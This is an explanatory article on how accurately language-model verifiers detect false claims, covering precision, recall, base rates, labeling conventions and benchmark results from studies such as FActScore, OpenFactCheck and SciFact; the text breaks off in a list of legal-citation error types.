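# How accurately language-model verifiers detect false claims: precision, recall and base rates

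## What a language-model verifier does and how its errors are counted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that mixes true statements with false ones. Checking such text by hand is slow. For *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues paid freelancers to check short machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. A typical biography contained between 26 and 41 separate facts and cost about $4 to check.

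A language-model verifier is a language model, or a chain of software steps built around one, that checks claims. It either accepts a claim as true or supported by evidence, or flags it as false or unsupported.

Developers use verifiers to score models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on an August model update, gives the share of claims in which a grading model with web access found an error, and the share of responses with at least one. Developers can also use verdicts on claims as a reward in training. The scheme in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives the generator, the model that wrote the claims, one point per correct claim and subtracts a small fixed amount for every claim, which discourages padding. A verifier can also check a model's answers before they reach readers, blocking an answer or marking the doubtful parts. The checking tool that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024)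 built for *OpenFactCheck* works this way and displays its evidence and reasons next to each judgment.

In these roles, a verifier that misses false claims makes a model look more accurate than it is, rewards the model for inventing things, and lets the inventions reach the reader. A verifier that flags true claims also does harm, and the two kinds of error need to be counted separately.

### From an answer to a list of verdicts

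Suppose a model gives this answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1899. Gustave Eiffel's company built it, and it stands over the city like an iron giraffe. Eiffel ate breakfast there on the opening morning.

The tower opened in 1889, so the answer contains at least one error. Most verifiers for long answers would look for errors in three steps, which *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls decompose, search and verify.

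In the first step, extraction, a language model rewrites the answer as a list of claims that a checker can judge one at a time. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "it" has to become "the Eiffel Tower". The original FActScore extractor left pronouns in place and produced items like "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing whose credits they are. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) fixed this by showing the extractor up to three sentences before the sentence being processed and one after it. It also told the extractor to skip opinions, advice and fiction. These changes remove the giraffe and leave three claims, about the opening in Paris in 1899, the company and the breakfast.

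An extractor can split text into larger or smaller claims. Song and colleagues keep an event together with its time and place, so the first sentence yields a single claim, which is false because the year is wrong. Min and colleagues split text into "atomic facts" with one piece of information each, so the same sentence yields a true claim (the tower opened in Paris) and a false one (it opened in 1899). The share of false claims in a text therefore depends on how finely it is split. *ElementCheck* (2026) warns that extraction by a language model often adds errors of its own, and finer splitting doesn't reliably improve the final verdict. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting sentences into atomic facts raised GPT-4's average score from 75.3 to 75.6 but multiplied time and cost by two to four. That test supplied the evidence in advance, and a system that has to find its own may still need small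 claims to search with.

In the retrieval step, Song and colleagues send each claim to Google as a query and keep the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. Their annotators found that the top result supported or contradicted the claim only 35.6% of the time, and the last result 13.3%. Zheng and colleagues found that earlier pipelines, which search claim by claim, ran between 36 and 104 searches per answer, and that a quarter to two thirds of the links were repeats. Their system groups claims about the same entity and searches only when its confidence is low, which reduces the count to about 3.4 searches per answer.

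The verifier's last step is to give a verdict on each claim. For the Eiffel Tower answer, a search should turn up the year 1889, so the verifier should flag the first claim and accept the second. It will probably find no evidence for or against the claim about breakfast, and how it should judge that claim depends on what the verifier is for.

### Three set-ups

Some verifiers don't run the full pipeline and judge a claim only from what the model learned in training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) defines this task so that the score may depend only on the text of the claim. Skipping retrieval avoids its mistakes and its delay, which can range from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds per claim. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) uses the same approach in its experiment.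 The prompt gives a technical definition and asks whether it is correct, and the model answers true or false with an explanation.

Other verifiers check a claim against a supplied document. MiniCheck, for example, takes a sentence and a document and returns "supported" or "unsupported". Given several documents, it accepts the sentence if any one of them supports it. Such verifiers are suited to checking whether a summary is faithful to its source, or whether a chatbot's answer is faithful to the company files it draws on.

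In the remaining set-up, the verifier searches the web. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model o3 listed the factual claims in a response. Other copies of o3 then checked the claims in batches of ten by browsing the web, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

The correct verdict on a claim can depend on what the verifier checks it against. For example, a summary of a news article might correctly add that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 when the article never mentions the date. A verifier with web access should accept the addition, while one checking the summary against the article should flag it.

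### False is not the same as unsupported

A false claim contradicts the facts, whereas an unsupported claim may well be true but is not established by the evidence at hand. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built this distinction into *FEVER*, a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators marked as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. One of their examples is "Shakira is Canadian". A sentence calling her a Colombian singer does not rule this out, because people can hold two citizenships, so the guidelines called for "not enough information" unless the annotator found more explicit evidence.

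Many later datasets merge the two labels, even though one can far outnumber the other. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against search results. The evidence supported 176 of them (55%), contradicted 9 (2.8%) and left 135 open (42%). Because contradicted claims were so rare, they were combined with the open ones into a single "unsupported" class. MiniCheck also merges the two. A verifier could accept all nine contradicted claims, flag the 135 open ones, and still catch 94% of the "unsupported" class. A high score on such labels is therefore weak evidence that a verifier detects outright falsehoods.

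Min and colleagues categorized 30 examples from the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI that had been labeled "not supported" in their own study. Single sentences in Wikipedia directly contradicted 43% of them. Another 23% were unsupported mostly because the relevant page didn't mention something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. The rest included subjective statements and annotation mistakes. In one case Wikipedia itself was inconsistent and partly wrong, and errors like this mean that a claim can also be false when the chosen source supports it. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures support by a given source, not truth in general.

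### The four outcomes

To count errors, a researcher needs a reference label for each claim, usually a human judgment of whether it is true. Annotators sometimes disagree about these labels, but we assume for now that they are correct. Each claim then has one of four outcomes, depending on whether it is true and whether the verifier flags it. For example, a verifier might check 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and flag 70% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones.

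| | Verifier flags | Verifier accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 140 (caught) | 60 (missed) | 200 |
| True claims | 80 (false alarms) | 720 (rightly accepted) | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Recall on false claims is the share of false claims that the verifier flags, which in the table is 140/200, or 70%. The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that it accepts, 60/200, or 30%. These two rates always add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of true claims that the verifier flags, 80/800, or 10%.

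The precision of flags is the probability that a flagged claim is false. From the first column, it is 140/220, or 64%. The verifier flags only one true claim in ten, but more than a third of its flags are on true claims because true claims are four times as common as false ones. The same verifier would have a different precision if the share of false claims in the input were different.

Researchers often want a single number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class:

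$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.636 \times 0.70}{0.636 + 0.70} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A verifier that flagged all 1,000 claims would have perfect recall and 20% precision. Its F1 would be 0.33, while the ordinary average would be 0.60.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims flagged, here (90% + 70%)/2 = 80%. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 86%. A program that accepted every claim would reach 80% plain accuracy on these claims but catch no false ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing at random. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of the field, *Hallucination to Truth*, that the usual classification measures can mislead in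 this way when one label is much more common than the other.

### Papers that count acceptance as the positive outcome

Precision, recall and F1 depend on which outcome is called "positive". The definitions above treat a false claim as positive. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) does the same, coding a hallucinated claim as 1 and a faithful one as 0. Many papers do the reverse. MiniCheck codes a supported claim as 1. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers it accepts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of models that check solutions to problems, also treats acceptance as positive.

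The meaning of "false positive" depends on which class is called positive. It is a correct claim that the verifier flags when "unsupported" is the positive class, and a false claim that the verifier accepts when "supported" is. Even a single paper can mix the two conventions. MiniCheck's introduction says a low false positive rate is needed because most generated statements are correct, which only makes sense if a false positive is a false alarm, but the paper's labels make "supported" the positive class.

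The table below translates the terms of papers that count acceptance as positive, with the values for the example verifier.

| Term in the paper | What it measures | Example verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, sensitivity, true positive rate | Share of true claims accepted (one minus the false alarm rate) | 90% |
| Specificity, true negative rate | Recall on false claims | 70% |
| False positive rate | False acceptance rate | 30% |
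| False negative rate | False alarm rate | 10% |
| Precision | Share of accepted claims that are true | 92% |
| F1 | F1 for true claims | 0.91 |
| Balanced accuracy | The same in both conventions | 80% |

A paper could therefore correctly report 92% precision, 90% recall and an F1 of 0.91 for this verifier, even though it misses 30% of the false claims and more than a third of its flags are wrong. Some papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which is 0.79 here.

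The software-terminology study reports a true negative rate, which is the same as recall on false claims. Zheng and colleagues report a "false support rate", the share of unsupported claims that a verifier labels as supported. Before any special training, the small open model Qwen3-8B had a false support rate of 89% on one of their two test sets, so its recall on unsupported claims was 11%. The caveat about merged labels applies here because their labels mark claims as supported or unsupported.

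Precision takes more work, because the share of acceptances that are right does not by itself reveal the share of flags that are right. The missing ingredient is the base rate, the share of false claims in the input. Write $b$ for the base rate, $R$ for recall on false claims and $A$ for the false alarm rate. Then

$$\text{precision of flags} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)A} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.64$$

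If a paper reports only precision and recall for acceptance, readers can use the base rate to reconstruct the whole table. Suppose a verifier checks 800 true claims and 200 false ones. With 90% recall, it accepts 720 of the true claims. With 92.3% precision, it accepts 780 claims in total, so it accepts 60 false claims and rejects the other 140.

Wang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by reporting precision, recall and F1 separately for true and false claims. They also include a dummy checker that calls every claim true. On Factcheck-Bench, one of their datasets, the dummy has an F1 of 0.88 for true claims, and none of the real systems they tested gets above 0.84. The dummy's F1 for false claims is zero. When a paper doesn't state which outcome it counts as positive, the recall of a dummy like this shows which it is, because accepting every claim gives 100% recall only if acceptance is the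 positive outcome.

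## Measuring detection claim by claim

Researchers test verifiers on single claims by collecting answers from language models, splitting the answers into claims, and having people label each claim as true or false. Every verifier then judges the same claims, and the researchers score its verdicts on true and false claims separately. Choices at each step can change a verifier's score even when the verifier stays the same.

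### Collecting and labeling the claims

Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, began with 1,136 questions and ChatGPT answers. Labeling a short answer took 15 to 30 minutes even with a purpose-built tool, so they looked for answers with many errors. They kept all 45 cases that Twitter users had posted as hallucinations or that team members had thought up. They kept only 70 of the other answers, those in which an automatic checker had found fewer than 20% of the claims supported. After some exclusions, 94 answers remained.

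The automatic checker was poor at picking out answers with errors. Annotators found factual errors in only 24 of the 55 answers that it selected and that stayed in the set. Using the checker may also have made the set easier, because answers whose errors it accepted would have scored higher and been left out. Because the team looked for errors, the share of false claims in the set can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT was wrong in ordinary use.

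ChatGPT split the answers into claims, and annotators corrected the list. The final list had 678 claims, 661 of them worth checking. A search system then fetched five passages of evidence for each claim. Ten annotators, from master's students to professors, worked in pairs. The two members of each pair labeled separately, then compared results and discussed their disagreements, with a third person helping on hard cases. They discarded any cases they couldn't resolve.

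The annotators judged 472 claims true and 159 false, and could not decide on 30. For a third of the claims, they had to search by hand because the fetched passages were not decisive. They did so for 76 of the false claims (48%) and 125 of the true ones (26%). A verifier that relied on the same automatic search would therefore lack decisive evidence for almost half of the false claims.

### The OpenFactCheck experiment

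*OpenFactCheck* (Wang et al.) tested six fact-checking systems on this set and two others. FacTool-QA has 233 claims from answers to knowledge questions, 24% of them false, and FELM-WK has 532 claims about world knowledge, 28% of them false. The systems skipped the extraction step, so they all judged the same list of claims. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are now obsolete, but the results are still useful practice in reading such a test. Each cell below gives precision, recall and F1 on false claims.

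| System, model and source of evidence | Factcheck-Bench | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Always "false" | 0.19 / 1.00 / 0.33 | 0.24 / 1.00 / 0.39 | 0.28 / 1.00 / 0.43 |
| FActScore, Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia | 0.34 / 0.56 / 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.52 / 0.41 | 0.34 / 0.46 / 0.39 |
| FActScore, GPT-3.5, Wikipedia | 0.31 / 0.60 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.59 / 0.40 | 0.36 / 0.43 / 0.39 |
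| FacTool, Llama 3 8B, web | 0.40 / 0.56 / 0.47 | 0.32 / 0.91 / 0.47 | 0.30 / 0.79 / 0.44 |
| FacTool, GPT-3.5, web | 0.37 / 0.62 / 0.46 | 0.39 / 0.84 / 0.53 | 0.35 / 0.54 / 0.43 |
| Perplexity.ai, web | 0.40 / 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.31 / 0.35 |
| Factcheck-GPT, GPT-4, web | 0.52 / 0.80 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.55 / 0.44 / 0.49 |

The first two rows are dummy programs that give every claim the same verdict. Any real system should have a higher F1 than the program that labels every claim false, but on FELM-WK, three of the six systems have a lower F1 and a fourth ties with it.

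Recall alone can be misleading because it doesn't count true claims that are wrongly flagged. FacTool with Llama 3 caught 91% of the false claims in FacTool-QA, the highest recall of any real system in the table, but it also flagged 62% of the true ones.

Factcheck-GPT, which the Factcheck-Bench team built, has the best F1 on all three sets. Its F1 on Factcheck-Bench is 0.63, and even there almost half of the claims it flags as false are true. It also took 7.7 hours to check 765 claims, which FacTool checked in half an hour.

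The rows in this comparison may not cover the same claims. The published label counts for Factcheck-Bench show that 25% of claims are false, but the precision of the always-false program implies 19%, and the figures for Factcheck-GPT fit only a set with about 28%. Since precision rises with the base rate, part of Factcheck-GPT's lead could come from being tested on a set with a higher share of false claims.

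Wang and colleagues conclude that false claims are consistently harder for these systems than true ones. Their F1 scores are weak evidence for this because F1 favors the larger class, here the true claims. Even random guessing scored between 0.56 and 0.66 on true claims and between 0.27 and 0.37 on false ones. Recall is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on class size. By that measure, the systems did worse on false claims in 12 of the 18 combinations of system and dataset and better in the other six. On Factcheck-Bench, for example, both Factcheck-GPT and Perplexity.ai recognized a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones. False claims therefore tended to be harder, most clearly on FELM-WK, but not consistently.

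Their suggested explanation is that a search for a false claim tends to return useless evidence. The hand searches for Factcheck-Bench fit this explanation, and *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) confirms that poor retrieval can lower a verifier's accuracy. In that paper, a model judged 63 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset. Its accuracy was 38% with passages from a single search, 48% when it could search again, and 87% with the dataset's own evidence. The gap was much smaller on 55 climate claims, where accuracy was 60% after a single search and 71% with the dataset's evidence. These samples are small, and overall accuracy doesn't show whether poor retrieval causes more errors on false claims than on true ones.

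### When the verifier extracts its own claims

A verifier for long answers has to find the claims before it can judge them, and its list will differ from the annotators'. In Factcheck-Bench, ChatGPT and the annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims. A test of the whole pipeline therefore has to match each predicted claim to a labeled one.

Zheng and colleagues match claims by the similarity of their wording. Each predicted claim can pair with at most one labeled claim, and the two must reach a similarity of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only matched pairs count toward the verdict scores. A separate score covers extraction. If $M$ is the set of matched pairs, $\hat{C}$ the set of predicted claims and $C$ the set of labeled ones, then

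$$P_{\text{ext}} = \frac{|M|}{|\hat{C}|}, \qquad R_{\text{ext}} = \frac{|M|}{|C|}$$

and the extraction F1 is their harmonic mean.

Under this rule, a false claim that the extractor misses does not lower the verdict score. Suppose a test set has 100 false claims, the extractor reproduces 70 of them, and the verifier flags 42 of those 70. Recall on matched claims is 60%, but the verifier flags only 42% of all the false claims in the text.

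The same rule also means that competing systems are tested differently. On the human-labeled set that Zheng and colleagues used, extraction F1 ranged from 31% for the FActScore pipeline to 74% for their own system. A low F1 can mean that a system missed labeled claims or produced many extra ones. When Zheng and colleagues looked at individual cases, they mostly found extra claims.

In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to extract and judge claims in a single pass. They measured how many reference claims it judged correctly, judged incorrectly or missed. The model judged 66% correctly and 17.6% incorrectly, and missed 15%. GPT-4o, prompted with a few examples, judged 19.3% correctly and 8.2% incorrectly, and missed 71.2%. Excluding the missed claims would have made the two look similar, with 79% and 70% of verdicts correct.

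The results also depend on how claims are matched. In one test by Rajendhran and colleagues, 23.7% of their model's claims counted as correct when they required identical wording, and 71.6% did when another language model decided whether two claims meant the same. Loose matching can also pair claims that have different meanings. "The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1899" differs from the correct statement by one digit, so a similarity score would pair the two. If an extractor corrected the year and the verifier accepted the result, the extractor's mistake would count against the verifier.

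Overlapping claims also distort scores, because a single error can count several times. When Song and colleagues compared their extractor with the one in SAFE, an earlier pipeline, their annotators complained that SAFE split text so finely that claims repeated one another.

### Wrong and disputed labels

All these scores assume that the reference labels are right, but some of the labels don't come from people. Rajendhran and colleagues used the verdicts of an older verifier, VERISCORE, as their reference, so their figures measure agreement between two automated systems. Zheng and colleagues drew the larger of their two test sets, with 22,532 claims, from the same source.

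Human labels contain errors too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,749 items from 14 datasets, each with a document and a statement that the document might or might not support. Four language models judged every item. People examined an item when at least one model disagreed with the human label and three model judges found no fault with that model's reasoning. Of these 344 items, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and 68 had the right label. The answer to one ambiguous item depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

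About 16% of the labels in the collection were wrong or ambiguous, mostly those on unsupported statements, which verifiers are meant to catch. After the corrections, the number of unsupported statements fell from 869 to 693, while the number of supported ones rose from 872 to 897. MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth among the nine verifiers.

A short calculation shows the effect on recall. Let $e$ be the share of claims labeled false that are really true. If the verifier treats these like any other true claims, it flags them at its false alarm rate $A$, and the measured recall is

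$$R_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)R + eA$$

With $e$ at 10%, a verifier with a real recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% would appear to have a recall of 82%. Wrong labels reduce apparent recall more for better verifiers.

Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% to the original datasets, because they had already filtered out unclear and trivial items and balanced the labels. Their procedure also can't find a wrong label that matches all four models' verdicts. Since people reviewed a label only when at least one model's verdict differed from it, every correction moved a label toward some model's verdict, which partly explains the higher scores afterward.

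Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, also rechecked dataset labels against model outputs. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find unsupported content in news summaries from two datasets, then reviewed 141 summaries on which the two models and the dataset label did not all agree. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. Across both datasets, they agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where the models had flagged a summary labelled consistent, and in 27 of the 40 where the models had accepted one labelled hallucinated. The original annotators had evidently overlooked some errors, and a verifier that found them would have had those correct detections counted as false alarms.

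These percentages probably make the models look better than they are. The two reviewers co-wrote the paper and saw the models' explanations before deciding. When they could not agree, the case was decided by a vote among five labels, two of which came from the models. In a stricter design, people would relabel a random sample, including undisputed items, without seeing any verdicts.

Even with correct labels, a benchmark is a poor test of detection if a detector can infer the labels from how the benchmark was made. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six hallucination benchmarks and found that four put both the correct and the hallucinated answer into the prompt. On HaluEval, a widely used benchmark whose answer pairs came from ChatGPT, a crude detector that only compares the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a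 random hallucinated item above a random correct one, so chance is 0.5. The same detector scored between 0.69 and 0.89 on the other three, and no better than chance on the two benchmarks where models had written their answers freely.

Most of the methods in that study read a model's internal activations instead of checking claims against evidence, so the results don't apply directly to the verifiers discussed here. But any test that uses deliberately written false claims has the same risk, because a verifier may learn the style of invented errors, which helps little with the errors models make on their own. Factcheck-Bench avoids this problem by taking its claims from real answers.

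### Unsupported claims are not all false

Labels can also be accurate but measure something other than factual correctness. Many benchmarks compare a model's answer with a short reference answer and label anything the reference doesn't contain as a hallucination. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person label 900 answers for factual correctness and then asked language models to label the same answers.

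When asked whether the reference supported each answer, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers. When the prompt distinguished missing information from contradicted information, it flagged only 76 but missed 47 wrong answers, up from 4. The change affected Claude Opus 4.7 much less, with false alarms falling from 84 to 54. Many of the false alarms came from true details that the reference omitted. Testing a verifier against the stricter labels from the first prompt would therefore penalize it for accepting true statements.

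The gap between unsupported and false claims grows as topics become more obscure. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and then following suitable links from each article to new ones. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and used outside evidence to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. The table gives the results with Wikipedia as the evidence.

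| Links from the starting article | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The refuted share never exceeds 2%. With only two labels, supported and unsupported, the unsupported share would rise from 6% to 44%, and a reader who took "unsupported" to mean "false" would conclude that the model was making up seven times as much. A claim that one source doesn't support may be supported by another. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and neither supported nor refuted the other six. When Saeed and Razniewski switched to a curated set of other websites, they found support for five of those six.

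They infer that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that the evidence runs out. The first inference goes too far, because a model is more likely to invent details where few sources exist, and no source would refute an invented detail about an obscure subject. The refuted share does stay low at every distance, but only among the claims that Wikipedia could settle. Elsewhere in the paper, they concede that the open claims could be rare knowledge or plausible hallucination.

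The refuted share is uncertain. In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), the companion paper on the method, a person reviewed 99 of the judge's Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and counted only 24 claims as refuted, compared with the judge's 33. This suggests that the judge refutes too readily. However, a separate trial of 500 articles with the same generation settings had a refuted share of 4.5%.

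Even if every "supported" and "refuted" verdict is correct, anywhere from 1% to 44% of the claims six links out could be false. A verifier that flagged every claim it could not confirm would flag 44% of these claims, and its precision could be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

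## How often verifiers accept false claims, and when they reject true ones

A verifier leans toward acceptance if its false acceptance rate is higher than its false alarm rate, and toward rejection if it is lower. Either lean can be extreme. One model discussed below accepted 97% of unsupported claims, and another rejected 75% of supported ones.

### Claims in long answers

Zheng and colleagues tested six general-purpose models. Each model received a question and a long answer, then listed the answer's claims and judged them from memory in a single call. The study also tested four pipelines that search for evidence and run on GPT-4.1. One of these, FIRE, keeps searching until it can judge a claim. The table gives the share of unsupported claims that each verifier accepted.

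| Verifier | Machine-labeled set | Human-labeled set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no search | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 89% | 90% |
| Qwen3-max, no search | 75% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 74% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 73% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE, search | 64% | 66% |
| FIRE, search | 64% | 48% |
| FActScore, search | 57% | 47% |
| VERISCORE, search | 55% | 50% |

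The machine-labeled set comes from the VeriFastScore data, which the VERISCORE pipeline labeled. Rajendhran and colleagues, who released the data, call a claim unsupported if the evidence lacks or contradicts even one of its details.

In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) built the human-labeled set from 400 long answers. *ElementCheck* reports that the prompts range from biographies to requests for advice. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims and gave each claim one of five labels. Three of the labels count as unsupported: refuted, conflicting evidence, and too little evidence to decide. Zheng and colleagues used 6,954 of the claims.

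Both sets give false and unconfirmed claims the same label, so accepting an unconfirmed claim counts as a false acceptance even if the claim is true and the model learned it in training.

When Zheng and colleagues ran VERISCORE with GPT-4.1, it also disagreed with many of the machine labels, accepting 55% of the claims that VERISCORE had originally labeled unsupported. Newer search results, a different underlying model and loose matching of claims may all have contributed. Some of the "false acceptances" on this set are therefore probably disagreements between two runs of similar software. The human-labeled set is better evidence, and even there every verifier in the table accepted at least 41% of the unsupported claims.

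Search reduced the acceptance of unsupported claims only modestly, and not in every pipeline. On the human-labeled set, GPT-4.1 accepted 61% of unsupported claims without search. Three of the search pipelines built on it accepted about half of these claims, while another, SAFE, accepted 66%. Both Claude models accepted fewer without search than any of these pipelines did with it.

Zheng and colleagues don't publish false alarm rates, but their macro-F1 scores allow a rough estimate for the machine-labeled set. They removed the prompts written for invented personas, and about 32% of the claims in the rest of the original data are unsupported. At that base rate, the scores imply that GPT-4.1 without search flagged about 3% of supported claims, while the four pipelines flagged 11% to 19%. The pipelines therefore caught more unsupported claims partly because they flagged more claims overall,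 both supported and unsupported. Their balanced accuracy was 63% to 64%, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1 alone.

Two smaller checks also found that verifiers lean toward accepting claims. Wan and colleagues scored their 400 answers with four older systems, including VERISCORE and SAFE. The answers' average factuality score was 0.79 under human labels and between 0.90 and 0.99 under the four systems. This score also rises with the number of claims, so systems that extract too many claims would overrate answers even if their verdicts were right. In the other check, VeriFastScore reports a review by its first author of 401 of the model's verdicts against the evidence the model had received. About 8.5% were wrong, and 76% of the errors were unsupported claims that the model had accepted.

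Training can reduce false acceptances. After Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to search and judge claims, it accepted 42% of unsupported claims on the machine-labeled set and 36% on the human-labeled set.

### Feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested models on code instead of facts about the world and found that the models leaned strongly toward acceptance. The researchers asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. All 14 models then marked each piece of feedback valid or invalid, given the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results.

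Human experts labeled the 5,973 feedback items from six of the models. They judged 453 (7.6%) invalid. Of these, 362 contained incorrect suggestions and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid items, but they typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Their plain accuracy can still be high because invalid items are so rare. Suppose a judge that accepts exactly 96% of valid items and catches exactly 25% of invalid ones checks 1,000 items, of which 924 are valid and 76 invalid. It accepts 887 of the valid items and catches 19 of the invalid ones, so 90.6% of its verdicts are right. A program that accepted everything would be right 92.4% of the time. The judge's balanced accuracy is only 60.5%.

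Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It detected 53.5% of the invalid items, the highest share of any judge, and accepted 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest. On the same 1,000 items, its plain accuracy would be about 81.5%, so choosing a judge by plain accuracy would exclude the one that detected the most errors. Its balanced accuracy, about 69%, is higher than the typical judge's.

The judges also tended to miss the same items. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14, so a majority vote could not have caught it. Only 2% was caught by every judge.

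These rates may not apply to factual claims. To recognize bad feedback, a judge has to work out what a program does, what the student was trying to do, and whether the suggested change would fix the program. Jain and colleagues expect similar leniency in other domains but did not test any. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and formatting problems initially made almost 10% of the verdicts unusable.

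### Strict and lenient verifiers on the same citations

Some verifiers make the opposite error. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five verifiers on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims paired with passages from papers. People had labeled 137 of the 208 pairs supported and the other 71 unsupported. In the unsupported pairs, the passage is on topic but contradicts the claim, so "unsupported" is much closer to "false" here than in the long-answer tests.

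| Verifier | Unsupported pairs caught | Supported pairs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 90% | 72% |
| OpenScholar's citation judge | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 46% | 69% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 30% | 63% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 25% | 61% |

DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, accepted only two of the 71 unsupported pairs but rejected 103 of the 137 supported ones. AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge whether a source supports a statement, accepted almost all the supported pairs but also almost half of the unsupported ones.

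Three of the verifiers in the table also give each pair a score, and this small test shows no clear difference in how well those scores separate the classes. AUROC was 0.90 for DeBERTa-NLI, 0.88 for AttrScore-3B and 0.87 for GPT-4o, with overlapping uncertainty ranges and a chance level of 0.5. DeBERTa-NLI looks like the worst verifier in the table when judged by verdicts alone, but much of the difference between the three verifiers' verdicts comes from where each one sets the threshold between accepting and flagging.

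Moving the threshold can make a lenient verifier strict. When Goo and colleagues raised AttrScore-3B's threshold to 0.83, it caught 90% of the unsupported pairs instead of 54%, but it would also flag about 46% of the citations in a collection of machine-written answers.

The wording of the prompt has a similar effect. On 802 other SciFact pairs, AttrScore-3B accepted 94% of the supported claims and caught 48% of the unsupported ones with the prompt that Goo and colleagues chose. With a more standard prompt, it accepted 87% and caught 72%. Goo and colleagues kept the more lenient prompt because they considered it worse to discard a genuine citation than to review an extra one, so the 54% in the table is partly a result of that choice.

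Error rates from SciFact also don't carry over to other texts. DeBERTa-NLI flagged 75% of SciFact's supported pairs and 97% of its unsupported ones. If these rates held everywhere, it would flag at least 75% of any set of citations. But it flagged only 18% of the 300 citations Goo and colleagues tested it on, which came from machine-written answers to scientific questions. Its false alarm rate must have been far lower there, perhaps because the answers stayed closer to the wording of their sources.

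The published agreement figures imply that AttrScore-3B flagged 13 of the 300 citations as unsupported and GPT-4o flagged 20, but that both flagged only 5 of the same citations. Two verifiers can therefore report similar shares of unsupported citations while flagging mostly different ones.

### Legal citations

The SciFact comparison used older and smaller models. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested 14 configurations of models released between 2024 and early 2026 on about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Each model read the text of the cited source and a paragraph with one citation marked, then answered whether the source supported the statement. If the citation named a page, the model saw only that page.

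Verma created errors at three levels of difficulty by altering real citations:

- **Easy:** a citation to an unrelated case replaces the original.
- **Medium:** a citation to another case from the same document replaces the original. This version exists only for court opinions.
- **Hard:** the case stays the same, but the page number changes.

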